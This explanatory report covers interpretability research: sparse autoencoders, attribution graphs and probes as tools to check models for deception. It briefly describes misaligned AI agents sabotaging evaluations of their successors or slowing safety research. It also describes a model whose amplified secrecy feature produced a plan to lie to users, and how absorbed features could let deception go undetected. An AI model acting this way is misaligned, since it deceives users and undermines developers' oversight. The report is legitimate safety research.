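The calculation treats the two dates as independent, but they probably are not. AI that can do AI research can also do interpretability research, so if capability arrives early, the scan might arrive sooner too. But developers would then depend on the work of models they could not yet check. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned agents in this position could sabotage evaluations of their successors, or slow the research meant to make those successors safer.

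### Why a single date misleads

These calculations assume that capability arrives in a single year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of sudden jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on work tasks. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The study covered only tasks that language models can attempt and counted minimally sufficient work as success, so it cannot rule out a jump in harder work such as research.

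The change is also happening in steps inside AI companies. Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broader direction and make the important decisions about releases.

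Each step requires a different level of maturity from interpretability. While people read and approve the work, a tool helps even if it only raises useful suspicions. Once AI agents review one another, fewer people are left to notice a deceptive agent, so developers need to know how often their tools miss one. Before agents approve releases, developers would need something close to assurance that the agents are not deceptive. Interpretability therefore has several deadlines, and the one for reviewing work has largely arrived at Anthropic, even though the experts' median date for AGI is 2050.

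A single date for the arrival of transformative AI would be a fair approximation if automated research suddenly made progress much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives forecasters' estimates of the chance that, within the next few years, AI will progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median is 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The report mentions bottlenecks that could prevent this, such as the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Without them, advances would come close together, and developers would have little time to check that a tool tested on one generation of models still worked on the next.

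## How sparse dictionaries work and how far they reach

Amodei's optimism about interpretability rests partly on researchers now being able to identify millions of features inside a commercial model, which nobody could do a year before his essay. Researchers find these features with sparse autoencoders, the main kind of sparse dictionary. A sparse dictionary is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Transcoders, another kind, imitate what one part of the model does to its input, which helps in tracing circuits. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of sparse dictionaries to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

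### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the model's activations at one place in the network, which might be a few thousand numbers, and produces a much longer list with one number for each feature. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original activations from the list. It stores a direction for each feature, multiplies that direction by the feature's number, and adds up the results.

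Let x be the activations. For each feature i, the encoder calculates a strength

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ. The decoder's reconstruction is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge number of activations:

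‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The term after it is a penalty on active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The earlier example of three colours stored in two numbers shows what the penalty does. Let red's direction be (1, 0), green's (−0.5, 0.866) and blue's (−0.5, −0.866). If green is present with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.732). An encoder whose weights match the three directions computes −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue, and sets the negatives to zero. The decoder multiplies green's direction by 2 and recovers the activations exactly. However, the three directions sum to zero, so red at 0.5, green at 2.5 and blue at 0.5 would also recover them exactly. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the correct answer and 0.35 for the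 other one, so training favours the correct answer.

The penalty also distorts the result slightly. If the encoder gives green a strength of 1.95, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty 0.195. The total, 0.1975, is lower than the exact answer's, so the dictionary learns to underestimate how strongly features are present. Several newer designs avoid this. One of them, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

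A few hundred numbers normally can't determine thousands of strengths, because many combinations fit. As Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity*, they can here only if nearly all the strengths are zero. The method therefore depends on the superposition hypothesis being roughly right.

### Naming features and turning them up

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. A language model given only the label then predicts where the feature will be active in new passages, and the label is scored by how accurate those predictions are. On tests of this kind, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that dictionary features were on average easier to interpret than neurons.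 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same when they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet.

A feature's label can correctly describe the text that activates it and still mislead an auditor, because the feature may be inactive on other text about the same concept. Templeton and colleagues checked four features, chosen because their meaning seemed clear, by having another model rate about 1,000 activations of each. When a feature was strongly active, the concept was nearly always there. They had much more trouble checking whether a feature is active every time its concept appears, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. An auditor needs this second check to know a tool's miss rate.

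Researchers also test a label by changing the feature's strength and watching what the model does. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activated on a misspelled variable in Python code. It also activated on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on other bugs such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to three times its highest natural value while the model read correct code, the model reported an error that was not there. When they set it to a large negative value while the model read faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The feature therefore affects how the model treats errors, as well as responding to them.

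The same experiment worked for a feature connected with secrecy. When the feature was turned up, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. Templeton and colleagues caution that having such a feature does not show that a model deceives anyone, since a model trained on many stories about betrayal will have a concept of it.

Turning a feature up or down does not always have a predictable effect, even when the feature is accurately labeled and matters to the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different contexts in a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, and recorded how each removal changed the model's scores for the next word. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, behaved more regularly than those that help the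 model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, where the effect depends on the word being copied.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and found features that were much less mixed, including ones for DNA sequences, uppercase text and surnames in citations. It was unclear at the time whether the method would work on a model that people actually use.

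Less than eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported that it did. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and found features far more abstract than those in the toy model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

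Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Amodei's figure of over 30 million features matches the total size of the largest dictionary, including dead entries. If models hold a billion concepts, as he guesses, the full dictionary covers about 3 per cent of them and the live features alone about 1 per cent. Some dead entries may be real features that are active less than once in 10 million tokens, so the true share could lie between the two. Both percentages would be lower if models hold more than a billion concepts.

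Templeton and colleagues also measured coverage. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, for instance, while rarely mentioned ones did not. They estimate from this that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

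A dictionary that has no feature for a concept can still express it through a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But an auditor who searched the list of features for New York City would not find it.

### What a reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 active features per token on average, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. They therefore did not capture up to about a third of it.

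The loss of performance may be larger or smaller than this share, since some of the missing variation may hardly affect the output while a small part may matter a great deal. The direct test is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Better reconstruction does not guarantee a better result on this test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a design called BatchTopK that reconstructs activations more accurately than TopK. But when BatchTopK's creators compared it with another design, JumpReLU, on how much the replacement harmed Gemma-2-2B's predictions, the results were mixed.

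Researchers can avoid this damage when they alter a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend saving the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to rebuild and adding it back after the change, so that the model works normally apart from the altered feature. This makes experiments cleaner, but nobody has interpreted the leftover part, and an auditor who examines only the features will miss anything it contains.

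### Splitting, absorption and unstable runs

A larger dictionary often uses several features for a concept that a smaller one represents with one, which researchers call feature splitting. Among the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the one with 1 million entries had one feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. The number of features found in a model therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size, which makes any estimate of coverage harder to interpret.

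Absorption is a more serious problem for an auditor, because it leaves gaps in a feature that seems to have a clear meaning. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that begin with L and another for lions, with perpendicular directions. For the word "lion", both should be active with strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. Training can instead change the lion feature's direction to combine both meanings. That feature then reconstructs the same activations alone with strength 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The L feature now stays inactive for "lion", although the model still represents that the word begins with L. Longer training will not remove absorption, because absorption lowers the loss. If a feature for deception had been absorbed, it could stay inactive during some deceptive acts. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature is not evidence that the information is absent.

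Dictionaries can also vary from one training run to the next, because training starts from random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to this starting point among the known weaknesses of the method. It also reports that the loss levels off early, while the feature directions are still close to their random starting values. If training mostly makes small adjustments to random directions, two runs on the same model could produce rather different features. However, Bricken and colleagues found enough similar features in different models to suggest that features exist independently of any one model.

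### Dictionaries against simple probes

Many researchers hoped that dictionary features would make better detectors than raw activations. Researchers usually compare these features with linear probes, simple detectors trained on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes using dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The result contributed to a change in the company's strategy. The most thorough comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), tested dictionary features in conditions where a ready-made list of concepts might help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, very unequal classes, and test data that differs from the training data. It found no consistent gain, according to Mallagundla and Patel (2026),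 who summarise both results in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*.

Some studies do favour dictionaries. One found that they beat raw activations at classifying unsafe text, and the Japanese company Rakuten has used dictionary features to detect personal data in real traffic, where they generalised from synthetic training data better than other kinds of probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues show how much such results depend on the method dictionaries are compared with. The study of unsafe text compared them with a classifier that uses only the activations at the last token. In the 2025 comparison, the advantage of dictionary features shrank when the plain probes could use all the tokens. The two studies used different models and data, so the choice of tokens may not fully explain why their results differ.

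Dictionaries have a worse record at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. On AxBench, a benchmark for both steering and concept detection, simpler methods often beat dictionary features. Researchers later tried to make an 8-billion-weight Llama model answer in a chosen language. A simple method, which adds the difference between the model's average activations on text in that language and on other text, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. A version that used dictionary features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two methods acted on different layers, so the dictionary may not be responsible for the whole gap.

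These results make sense because a dictionary's reconstruction leaves out a lot of information that a probe on raw activations can use and a probe on features can't.

### Random dictionaries and unreliable benchmarks

Dictionaries could be worse detectors than probes and still describe a model's features correctly. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check this, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary design the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, found 43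 per cent.

TopK did far better when all the features were equally common, reaching 99.9 per cent. But its success depends on knowing how many features to keep, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a separate experiment with 128 known features, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when the number of features it kept rose from 20 to 50.

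Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real activations from two small open models, keeping one part of each dictionary random. In one version, they froze the feature directions at their random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder's weights, which determine when a feature is active. In a looser version, they let the directions move a limited distance from where they started. If the standard tests detect real features, ordinary dictionaries should have beaten all of these easily.

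| Test | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The limits on the partly random dictionaries were weaker than they sound. In the loosest version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it could still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training could also adjust the parts that were not frozen. The experiment therefore shows that a good score on the standard tests is weak evidence that ordinary dictionaries learn something real, but it does not prove that they learn nothing real. Korznikov and colleagues interpret it the same way.

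Chanin (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, and found that two of its six main measures of quality should not be used. One of them removes the features most closely tied to, for example, one profession, then checks that a classifier for that profession fails while the classifiers for other professions still work. At some settings, dictionaries scored worse on this measure the longer they trained.

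Chanin also trained four similar dictionaries from three random starting points each, and checked whether 34 versions of the tests could tell them apart. Only seven could do so with confidence, and four of those measure reconstruction. On nine of the others, a different dictionary scored best from each starting point. The most reliable test, which measures how well a few features detect concepts across 113 datasets, also did poorly at separating variants of one design. Chanin could not check the labelling score against known features because his artificial features have no meaning in words, so it is still unclear what a high score proves.

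### Finding concepts that nobody listed

The main defence of dictionaries is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, because they need no target or labelled examples. A probe needs both, so it cannot reveal a concept its creators did not have in mind. Once the expensive training of a dictionary is done, anyone can look up which features are active in a puzzling response.

Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. Among the features active just before the answer, they found one for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. Turning that feature up made the model reveal the word and explain that it cannot forget. They also built directions from the same few examples without a dictionary, but they could not interpret any of these, and most failed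 to steer the model. The paper acknowledges that these directions might have worked better with more examples.

The defence is reasonable, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable list of features can support exploration even when a probe performs better on a fixed task. But this defence is harder to test than the case for detection, because researchers can score a detector against labelled examples and can't easily count the concepts an exploratory search missed. Absorption and missing rare features also affect exploration.

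The usual advice is not to use a dictionary for concepts known in advance. Mallagundla and Patel tested this advice on a task where dictionaries might still be useful. Their monitor labels the topic of each token as a model writes a response, so a company could notice, for example, when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. They generated 10,000 synthetic conversations about seven topics and trained the monitor on 7,000 of them, using activations from two small models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights. Inserting off-topic remarks, removing topics or reordering sections lowered its score by at most 5 points out of 100.

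A classifier without the dictionary could match the dictionary version's accuracy, but only if it was several times larger. The dictionary version reads 150 features from each of ten layers however large the model is, whereas the raw activations grow with the model. In this case the dictionary saves computation without making detection more accurate. That could matter to a developer who has to monitor every token of every response, but the result comes from small models and a task much easier than detecting deception.

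### How fast dictionaries have improved

Between October 2023 and May 2024, the largest dictionary in Anthropic's published work grew 256-fold, from 131,072 entries to 33.6 million, and the model studied changed from a toy to a commercial product, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei still used the Sonnet dictionary as his example of scale in an April 2025 essay.

A billion live features would be about 83 times the current 12 million. Templeton and colleagues say that the computing needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and that the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features if each concept has to appear in training a fixed number of times. On those assumptions, the computing needed grows with the square of the number of features, so a billion would need roughly 7,000 times as much, for a single layer of one medium-sized model.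 Better training methods that leave fewer dead entries would reduce this.

Progress in quality is much harder to measure. Researchers have proposed many new designs since 2024, and most have justified them with small improvements on the kinds of test Chanin examined. He warns that when such tests are noisy, researchers pursue changes that only look better and miss real improvements. As a result, nobody can say with confidence how much better 2026 dictionaries are than 2024 ones at finding a model's real features.

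## Tracing the steps of a computation with circuits

A sparse dictionary lists the features that were active when a model produced an answer, but does not show which of them led to it. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replies "Austin", features for Dallas, Texas and capitals are all active. The Texas feature may be a step on the way to "Austin", or it may respond to the word "Dallas" and have no effect on the reply. A circuit records which features make which others more or less active. With a reliable circuit, an auditor could tell whether a secrecy feature is active only because the user asked about a spy novel or is causing the model to lie.

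### Circuits found by hand

Barez and colleagues trace the modern study of circuits to work published in 2020, which treated image models as features connected by algorithms that people can understand. Image models suited this approach because a single weight links two neurons in neighbouring layers, so researchers could look up how strongly a neuron that detects wheels feeds into one that detects cars.

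Attention makes language models harder to trace. Most of these models are transformers, in which layers of neurons process the information at each token and attention layers copy information from one token to another. Each attention layer has several heads. For every token, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of numbers that determines which earlier tokens it copies from.

Two circuits from this period became standard examples. Induction heads, described in 2022, continue a phrase that has already appeared. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head attends to "Sally", the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, and the model predicts it. The indirect-object circuit, published in 2023, is the part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that handles one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the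 model has to produce "Mary".

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe this early work as largely manual. Researchers had to guess how a model might perform a task and then design tests for that guess. The results were still incomplete. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) retraced parts of the indirect-object circuit and found considerable detail that earlier studies had missed, including the nature of the circuit's redundant paths.

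In 2023 researchers automated part of the search for circuits with a program that altered one component after another and kept those that mattered for the task. The program had to run the model again at every step, so later methods used approximations to reduce the computation. But these programs only found the important components, and people still had to work out what each one did.

### Building a readable copy of the model

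The method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 starts by training a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's neurons. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, shows what the model represents at one point but not how the model computed it.

In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, the prediction is

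ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the features in the first three layers, and D₁₃ contains the directions that the first layer's features write into the third. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, which reduces the pressure to underestimate strong features.

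The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features across all layers. It averaged about 235 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5 per cent.

Substituting the transcoder for the neurons produces a replacement model, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. To leave out easy predictions, the test included only cases where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

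To match the original model more closely, researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record how the transcoder's output differs from the original's at every layer and token, and add these differences back as fixed quantities called error nodes. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

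### From one prompt to a graph

With the neurons replaced and the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the words of the prompt. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the strength of feature s and w is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, from a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.3, and from an error node that contributes −0.2. The total is 2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.7, and the Texas feature supplies most of it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders in a similar way, and needed only one forward and one backward pass through the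 model to find a circuit.

An attribution graph records all these contributions for one prompt and one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert the inputs to each node into shares that sum to 1, then multiply the shares along every path to the output. If Dallas supplies 40 per cent of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 50 per cent of what reaches the output, the path from Dallas through Texas has a share of 20 per cent. They add up the shares of all the paths from each node and keep the nodes with the largest totals. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500, and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

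Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into supernodes. In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for a made-up organization called the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this task.

Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. They set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's output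 as the most important evidence.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The resulting graph contains the route through Texas that Amodei describes. It also contains a step that his summary leaves out, in which features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Those features and the Texas features both help activate features for saying "Austin".

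The experiments on the original model mostly agreed with this. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the "say Austin" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

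The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model appears to reason in two steps and use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some context but not how common it is. Even in these cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor could tolerate this success rate if the failures were random, but they depend on the kind of computation involved.

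Some traces fail because they reach error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Attackers would also use unusual text like this.

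The method also cannot explain attention patterns, because it copies them from the original model. A graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model picked "(B) 1945". The graph traced this answer to the "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The older work on induction heads did explain why attention moved information, but on the Aunt Sally sentence, the 2025 method shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text.

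The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can be what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They compared a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they already suspected where to look.

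Faithfulness, or how closely the graph's mechanisms match those of the original model, is the hardest limit to measure. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same changes in the local replacement and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

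Making a graph easier to read can also make it less faithful. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. If these features reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter explanation is wrong.

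### One prompt and the general rule

The indirect-object circuit was meant to explain how a model handles every sentence of one type, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

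Researchers came closest to a general account with addition, because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one set of paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that the last digit is 5, and others estimate the size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92.

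Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers along something like a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders can "shatter" such a geometric structure because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

Even simple features may not carry over from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The transcoder's weights describe connections that hold for every prompt, which could give a more general picture, but many of the largest weights link features that never occur together. Filtering these out by how often features are active together also hides cases where one feature consistently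 switches another off.

### Automating the labour

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that understanding a graph takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. The slowest part is often reading the features and grouping them. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to automate this but found none good enough.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping with a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model described each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes, sorted the 50 most influential features into groups, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or dropped groups in a final pass. The researchers tested this on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated. A second step described each group in words, and a language model then had to use that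 description to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group and the five texts out of ten that activated it.

| Who formed the groups | Picked the right feature | Picked the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, using the 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| Random grouping | 22% | 55% |
| Expected from guessing | 10% | 50% |

These scores measure whether a group has a clear description, so they may favour a language model that sorts features by description. People sometimes group features by the role they play on a prompt, as with the three "Digital" features, and the test does not reward this. The scores also do not measure whether the graph is faithful to the model.

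Patel and colleagues then ran the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two it missed features that were present, and in the last the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups it found lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. On arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there.

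Grouping cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one, compared with one to two hours of a researcher's time. At 5 cents each, grouping 1,000 graphs would cost roughly $50, which makes broad searches possible, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model choose the ten most interesting for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the sentence never mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

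### Attention and larger models

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. An attention score depends on a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. With about 100 features active at each token, there are about 10,000 possible feature pairs for every pair of tokens, and a single behaviour may also be spread over several heads. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey et al.) presents its work on spread-out attention features as early results, of the kind colleagues share at a lab meeting.

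Researchers still lacked tools in 2026 to understand why a model attends to a particular token, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that year and proposes a new method to address this. HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic researchers describe on their Transformer Circuits Thread, helps people form and test hypotheses about one attention head at a time.

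Since March 2025, researchers have mostly applied the method to small models. Anthropic supported an open-source release of the tools in May 2025. It covered models with 1 and 2 billion weights, and a later version added one with 4 billion. By the time of the joint review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, including the step from Dallas through Texas, but the behaviours researchers found in small models were often less interesting.

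Other groups extended the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-weight model that processes both images and text, but human experts still derived the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to models that generate images and used the graphs to choose which features to alter. On one of these models, altering those features still destroyed the object in the picture about a third of the time.

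Computing time is one obstacle to tracing circuits in larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion weights takes about 210 hours on an H100, a widely used AI processor. Training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights takes about 3,844 hours. That is 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because the larger run uses more features and three times as much training text. Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training these transcoders at scale, may reduce the computing time.

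### How much faster, and at what

Of the resources needed to trace a circuit, labour has fallen most. Researchers once had to devise hypotheses and experiments for each circuit, but they can now trace one in hours, and a language model can group the features for cents. Patel and colleagues automated only the reading of a graph, and people still judged which results were worthwhile. Their method also ignores where in the network a feature sits and how features influence one another, both of which human researchers use.

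The range of behaviours researchers can explain has grown less than the models have. Within about two years, they went from one type of sentence in GPT-2 to poetry, arithmetic and refusals in a commercial model, and they no longer had to guess the mechanism in advance. But they also stopped claiming to explain a whole task. Each graph explains one output token, so a reply of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs, which would take 500 to 1,000 hours to annotate by hand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list graphs for contexts of thousands of tokens among their open questions, and current AI agents routinely work at that length.

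There is much less evidence of progress on faithfulness. The joint review tried to improve transcoders for GPT-2 by training them to match the original model's predictions. The replacement model's predictions got closer to the original's, but the share of influence that the graphs could trace back to the prompt, rather than to error nodes, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore imitate the original's output better while its graphs explain less of how that output was produced.

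## Reading activations with probes and language models

Tracing a circuit takes hours and often fails to explain the model's answer, so a developer who must soon decide whether to release a model may instead check its activations for one thing, such as a sign that it is deceiving the user. The oldest tool for this is the probe. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words, and have developed better ways to list the words that activations make a model more likely to produce.

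### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If x is the activations at one token, w the weights and b a constant, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b))).

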